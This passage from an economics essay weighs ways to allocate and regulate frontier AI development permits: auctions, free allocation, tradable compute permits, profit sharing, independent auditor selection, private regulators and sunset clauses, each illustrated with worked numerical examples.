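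An auction gives the permit to the firm that values it most, because each bidder drops out when the price exceeds the permit's value to it. Suppose the permit would earn either firm A or firm B $5 billion before safety costs. A plans to spend $600 million on testing and B plans to spend $100 million, so the permit is worth $4.4 billion to A and $4.9 billion to B. The other three firms are less efficient and value it at $4 billion. B wins at a price just above $4.4 billion. If B's weaker testing adds a 1% chance of an accident that would cost outsiders $100 billion, the expected harm is $1 billion, twice the $500 million B saves on testing.

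The highest bidder may have lower costs or a more reliable product, in which case the auction has worked well. But the highest bidder may also be an incumbent paying to keep a rival out.

The government can deal with the safety problem by making every bidder meet a standard before the auction. If all five firms had to run the $600 million tests, B would lose its advantage over A. *Advancing Regulation in Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2026) proposes an auction-based mechanism designed to give developers an incentive to deploy compliant models. Officials could also subtract each firm's expected harm from its bid, which would reduce B's bid from $4.9 billion to $3.9 billion and let A win. But they would have to estimate the harm, and bidders would lobby over the estimate.

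### The record of auctions and free permits

The American government began auctioning radio spectrum in 1994, after trying lotteries for cellular licences, and has since raised more than $200 billion. In 2000 Britain sold five licences for third-generation mobile networks for £22.5 billion. Paul Klemperer, an economist who helped design that auction, put the revenue at about €650 per head. Switzerland raised only about €20 per head later that year, because only four bidders remained for four licences and so paid the minimum price. The same could easily happen with frontier permits. If five capable laboratories bid for five permits, the government would collect little unless it set a high minimum price.

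Swedish officials chose which firms received third-generation mobile licences and charged them almost nothing. They rejected Telia, the state-controlled former monopoly, so officials don't always favour the best-connected firm. But applicants competed by promising coverage, and one winner, Orange, gave up without building the network it had promised. If officials awarded AI training licences this way, laboratories could make equally generous promises about safety and then fail to keep them.

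Auctions also leave firms something to lobby for. Britain reserved its largest licence for a new entrant, which helped competition but gave potential entrants a reason to lobby for such a rule. The United States gives small businesses discounts, and in 2015 regulators refused $3.3 billion of them to two companies backed by the satellite broadcaster Dish Network. Letting winners pay in instalments can also make licences harder to revoke. In 1996 a start-up called NextWave bid $4.7 billion, payable in instalments, and then went bankrupt. The Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that bankruptcy law prevented regulators from cancelling its licences for non-payment. A government that wants the power to revoke an AI permit should therefore require payment in advance.

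The European Union's carbon market is the best-known test of giving permits away. When it opened in 2005, governments gave at least 95% of the permits to existing polluters for free. Power companies still raised their prices as if they had paid for the permits, because using one meant giving up the chance to sell it. Jos Sijm, Karsten Neuhoff and Yihsu Chen estimated in 2006 that companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on 60% to 100% of the permits' market value. If permits traded at €20 a tonne and companies passed on 80% of that, a power station that emitted a million tonnes a year would gain €16 million a year.

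Governments had also issued too many permits, partly because firms had reason to exaggerate how many they needed. The price fell by more than half in spring 2006, when data revealed the surplus, and was close to zero by the end of 2007. From 2013 most power companies had to buy their permits. Free permits had given the rent to polluters but had not by themselves raised emissions, since the cap fixed the total. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph 2026) reports that emissions covered by the scheme have fallen by about 47%, though cheaper renewable energy also contributed.

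A government can also auction a subsidy by giving it to the firms that ask for the least. This gives firms less reason to overstate how much help they need. In 2020 the United States offered up to $16 billion for rural broadband this way and awarded only $9.2 billion. But regulators later rejected two of the largest winners, which together had won about $2.2 billion, because they doubted the companies could deliver. A compute subsidy would need similar checks, preferably before the bidding.

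### Tradable permits for computing

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan published by Thomas Larsen and five co-authors in 2026, recommends auctioning permits to build AI chips and robots. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, quote its main terms, under which countries would confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap the production of chips and robots. Companies would buy tradable permits from the government, and the revenue would pay for a "Citizen's Dividend".

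*Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, gives the scenario's assumptions. Production could grow fourfold each year. In 2032, the American cap would be 80 million robots and computing equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. A robot permit that year would cost about $200,000, though the reviewer expects a higher price, and the dividend would be $45,000.

Selling the permits would remove the largest reward for lobbying. At the scenario's price, the 80 million robot permits would be worth $16 trillion, so a firm that persuaded officials to give it 1% of them would gain $160 billion. But firms could still lobby over the cap. A company that had bought a million permits would lose $20 billion if a looser cap reduced their price by 10%, so it would oppose loosening the cap even if the danger had passed. The reviewer expects disputes over what counts as a robot and whether to allocate the international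 total according to population or existing robot numbers. China would prefer existing numbers if it had more robots, while a limit per person would reduce its lead over the United States.

Growiec and colleagues treat the scheme as a tax on chips and robots combined with a basic income. Owners would keep their capital but share its earnings with the public. The researchers think the scheme would be harder to avoid than an ordinary tax because companies would have to buy the permit before building anything.

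A cap on computing could slow every laboratory together, which is beneficial in most of the racing models. But carbon permits work because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while the same computation is more dangerous when a careless developer runs it. Under ordinary trading, a careful developer could sell its permits to a careless one.

Christoph proposes a risk multiplier, based on independent evaluations, that changes how many permits a training run needs. If a run's permits would normally cost $500 million, a developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 would pay $400 million, while one with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5 would pay $750 million. The $350 million difference would reward real safety work, but it would also reward a developer for influencing its evaluator. Developers might also split their work into runs below the threshold,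 a risk Christoph acknowledges.

### Recovering the rent later

A government that has already given permits away can still recover some of the rent through fees, taxes or shares in the company. Firms that expect these charges also have less reason to lobby for a permit. If the five identical firms in the Tullock contest expected to hand over 60% of the value of the $5 billion permit, they would spend $1.6 billion in total instead of $4 billion.

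The form of payment affects how careful the winner is. Suppose the holder of a $20 billion licence could save $1 billion by cutting corners, but doing so would raise the chance of losing the licence by 10 percentage points.

| How the government recovers the rent | What the owners would save | What they would expect to lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A price paid in advance | $1 billion | $2 billion | Takes care |
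| A fixed annual fee equal to 60% of the rent | $1 billion | $0.8 billion | Cuts corners |
| A 60% tax on profit, or a 60% public shareholding | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion | Takes care |

The fixed fee weakens the deterrent because a firm that loses its licence stops paying the fee. A profit tax or public shareholding doesn't weaken it, because the firm's saving from breaking the licence conditions and its loss from revocation shrink in the same proportion. This assumes that the government's share doesn't affect enforcement. A treasury that owned 60% of a developer would lose $12 billion by revoking its licence, which might make officials reluctant to revoke it.

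Several proposals would give the public a share of AI profits. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had suggested a national wealth fund, financed partly by AI companies, that would invest in such firms and pay the returns to citizens. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* proposes a tax that companies would pay in shares. The American government exchanged a subsidy for shares in August 2025, when it took about 10% of the chip maker Intel in return for $8.9 billion, mostly grants it had already awarded under the CHIPS Act. Changing the terms after awarding a grant recovers money for taxpayers but resembles rent extraction. Governments would avoid this by announcing the exchange before they award the grant.

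Irwin, Wu and Barez, in *Token Taxes*, propose a surcharge on the use of AI models instead. It would collect money where customers use a model, even if the developer is abroad. But it would apply regardless of how much rent a developer earns, if any, and competing developers would probably pass much of it on to customers.

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) models how much of the income from AI a government would need to collect to pay for a transfer worth 11% of American output. If it collected about 15%, AI would have to make automatable tasks 5.6 times as productive as automation did before AI. The requirement falls to 3.2 times at 33%, and the model's formula gives about 1.5 times if the government collected everything. Most of the reduction comes from raising the share from 15% to 33%, and full nationalisation could also raise operating costs.

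The model implies that a concentrated AI market produces more rent to tax, which gives a government that relies on this revenue a reason to protect the leading firms from competition. Nayebi warns that the result concerns revenue and is not an argument for monopoly.

### Who chooses the assessor

Most of these methods need someone to judge whether a developer is safe. In September 2026 California passed two laws about who may do this. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029, and SB 813 lets the state recognise some of them as independent verification organisations, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would impair their objectivity. The laws don't require developers to get an audit, but an audit can reduce their legal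 liability. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both laws, according to KultureGeek's *Californie : deux nouvelles lois sur l'IA renforcent les audits et la sécurité*.

Evaluators still sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, called this a possible conflict of interest. Milad Pira, a professor at California State University, Bakersfield, told KERO in *California creates independent AI auditors, but questions remain* that independence "is not about who writes the check" but about whether an auditor can tell the truth without consequences. However, a client who pays an auditor can usually impose consequences by hiring someone else the next year.

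In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report a two-year experiment with the state regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group continued to choose and pay its own auditors. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. Technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year these auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

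Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone.

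The Gujarat result is a strong argument against letting AI developers choose and pay their assessors, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act would. But repeat checks would be less reliable for safety plans than for soot, which a technician can measure again with the same instrument, because two honest assessors may disagree about whether a plan is adequate. Such checks would work best for narrow questions, such as whether a known jailbreak still defeats a model's safeguards. Gujarat also had hundreds of factories, whereas with six developers and three assessors, each assessor would soon meet the same developers again, and its staff might hope to work for them. Random assignment would probably still help, and a common fund would be cheap. Contributions of $10 million a year from each of six developers would provide $60 million for assessments.

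### Private regulators

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball proposes that a government commission should license several private bodies, each of which would write its own safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, submit to yearly audits and receive a certificate. People harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified developer's models could not sue the developer for damages unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball argues that competing bodies would find cheaper and better ways to regulate than a single agency would.

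Developers might choose the most lenient body. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, which would end the legal protection of every developer it had certified. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a lax body, because they would lose their own protection if another developer it had certified caused serious harm. But this also makes the penalty hard to use. If one body had certified most of the industry, the commission would have to expose careful developers to lawsuits to punish a careless one, and all of them would lobby against revocation.

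A broader objection is that developers and assessors would instead lobby the commission over which assessors to license. Developers would want it to approve assessors they expected to be lenient, and established assessors would want it to reject new competitors. Ball would have the commission judge only applicants' technical competence and independence, deny it broad powers to write rules, and let it license as many assessors as it likes. He also suggests making assessors' staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many of them come from the industry. These safeguards would leave less to gain from influencing the commission. But unlimited licences would also give developers more assessors to choose from, including lenient ones. Assigning assessors at random would prevent developers from choosing lenient ones, but it would also remove the competition for clients on which Ball's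 proposal depends.

The legal protection is valuable too. If a developer expected to pay $200 million a year in damages and certification cost $50 million, it would gain $150 million by joining, and some victims would go without compensation. Ball argues that lawsuits compensate people inefficiently, since victims receive only about half the money. He would also consider limiting the protection to smaller harms, such as incidents causing less than $500 million of property damage. That would preserve more of the incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

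### The transitional gains trap and sunset clauses

Privileges are easier to prevent than to remove, because abolishing one harms people who bought it at full price and never gained from it. Tullock called this the **transitional gains trap**. New York's taxi permits began at $10 each in 1937 and sold for more than $1 million in 2014. When ride-hailing apps entered the market, the price fell below $200,000. Many of the drivers who lost money had borrowed heavily to buy a permit, while the owners who made the large gains had already sold.

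Suppose an AI licence earns a rent of $1 billion a year and investors require a 10% return, so its first owners sell it for $10 billion. The buyers would lose that sum if the government abolished the licence. Abolition might be worth $12 billion to customers, so taxpayers could in principle compensate the owners and leave everyone better off. But if the government were known to pay such compensation, firms would have more reason to seek the next privilege.

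A **sunset clause**, which ends a law or privilege on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, can prevent the trap if investors expect the privilege to end on that date. A licence certain to end after five years would be worth $3.8 billion at the start and $0.9 billion with a year left. Its price would fall as the end approached, so nobody would lose an investment when it lapsed. But if investors expected an 80% chance of renewal every five years, they would pay $7.5 billion for the licence at the start of each term. Refusing renewal would then cost the owners almost as much as abolishing a permanent licence, so they would lobby hard to prevent it.

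The US Congress has extended some tax credits past their planned end and let others lapse. It created a credit for wind power in 1992, planned to end it in 1999, and extended it repeatedly. At the end of 2011, it let lapse an ethanol credit that cost about $6 billion a year. Ethanol producers had less reason to defend the credit because a separate law still required fuel companies to buy ethanol. The chip industry's campaign to extend its credit looks more like the wind case.

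A sunset would be more reliable if the law required the licence to be auctioned again when it expired, instead of letting legislators decide whether to renew it. The holder could keep the licence only by outbidding its rivals, and would have to lobby for a change in the law to avoid the auction.

But an expiring licence also gives its owner less reason to be careful. If breaking a safety rule adds 10 percentage points to the chance of revocation, the risk of losing the five-year licence outweighs a saving of up to about $380 million at the start of the term, but only about $90 million in the last year. The government could make up the difference by requiring a deposit that the developer would forfeit for breaking safety rules. A $3 billion deposit would raise the limit by $300 million throughout the term, even if the licence earned no rent. If the deposit earned a normal rate of interest,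 it would cost little to a developer that obeyed the rules.
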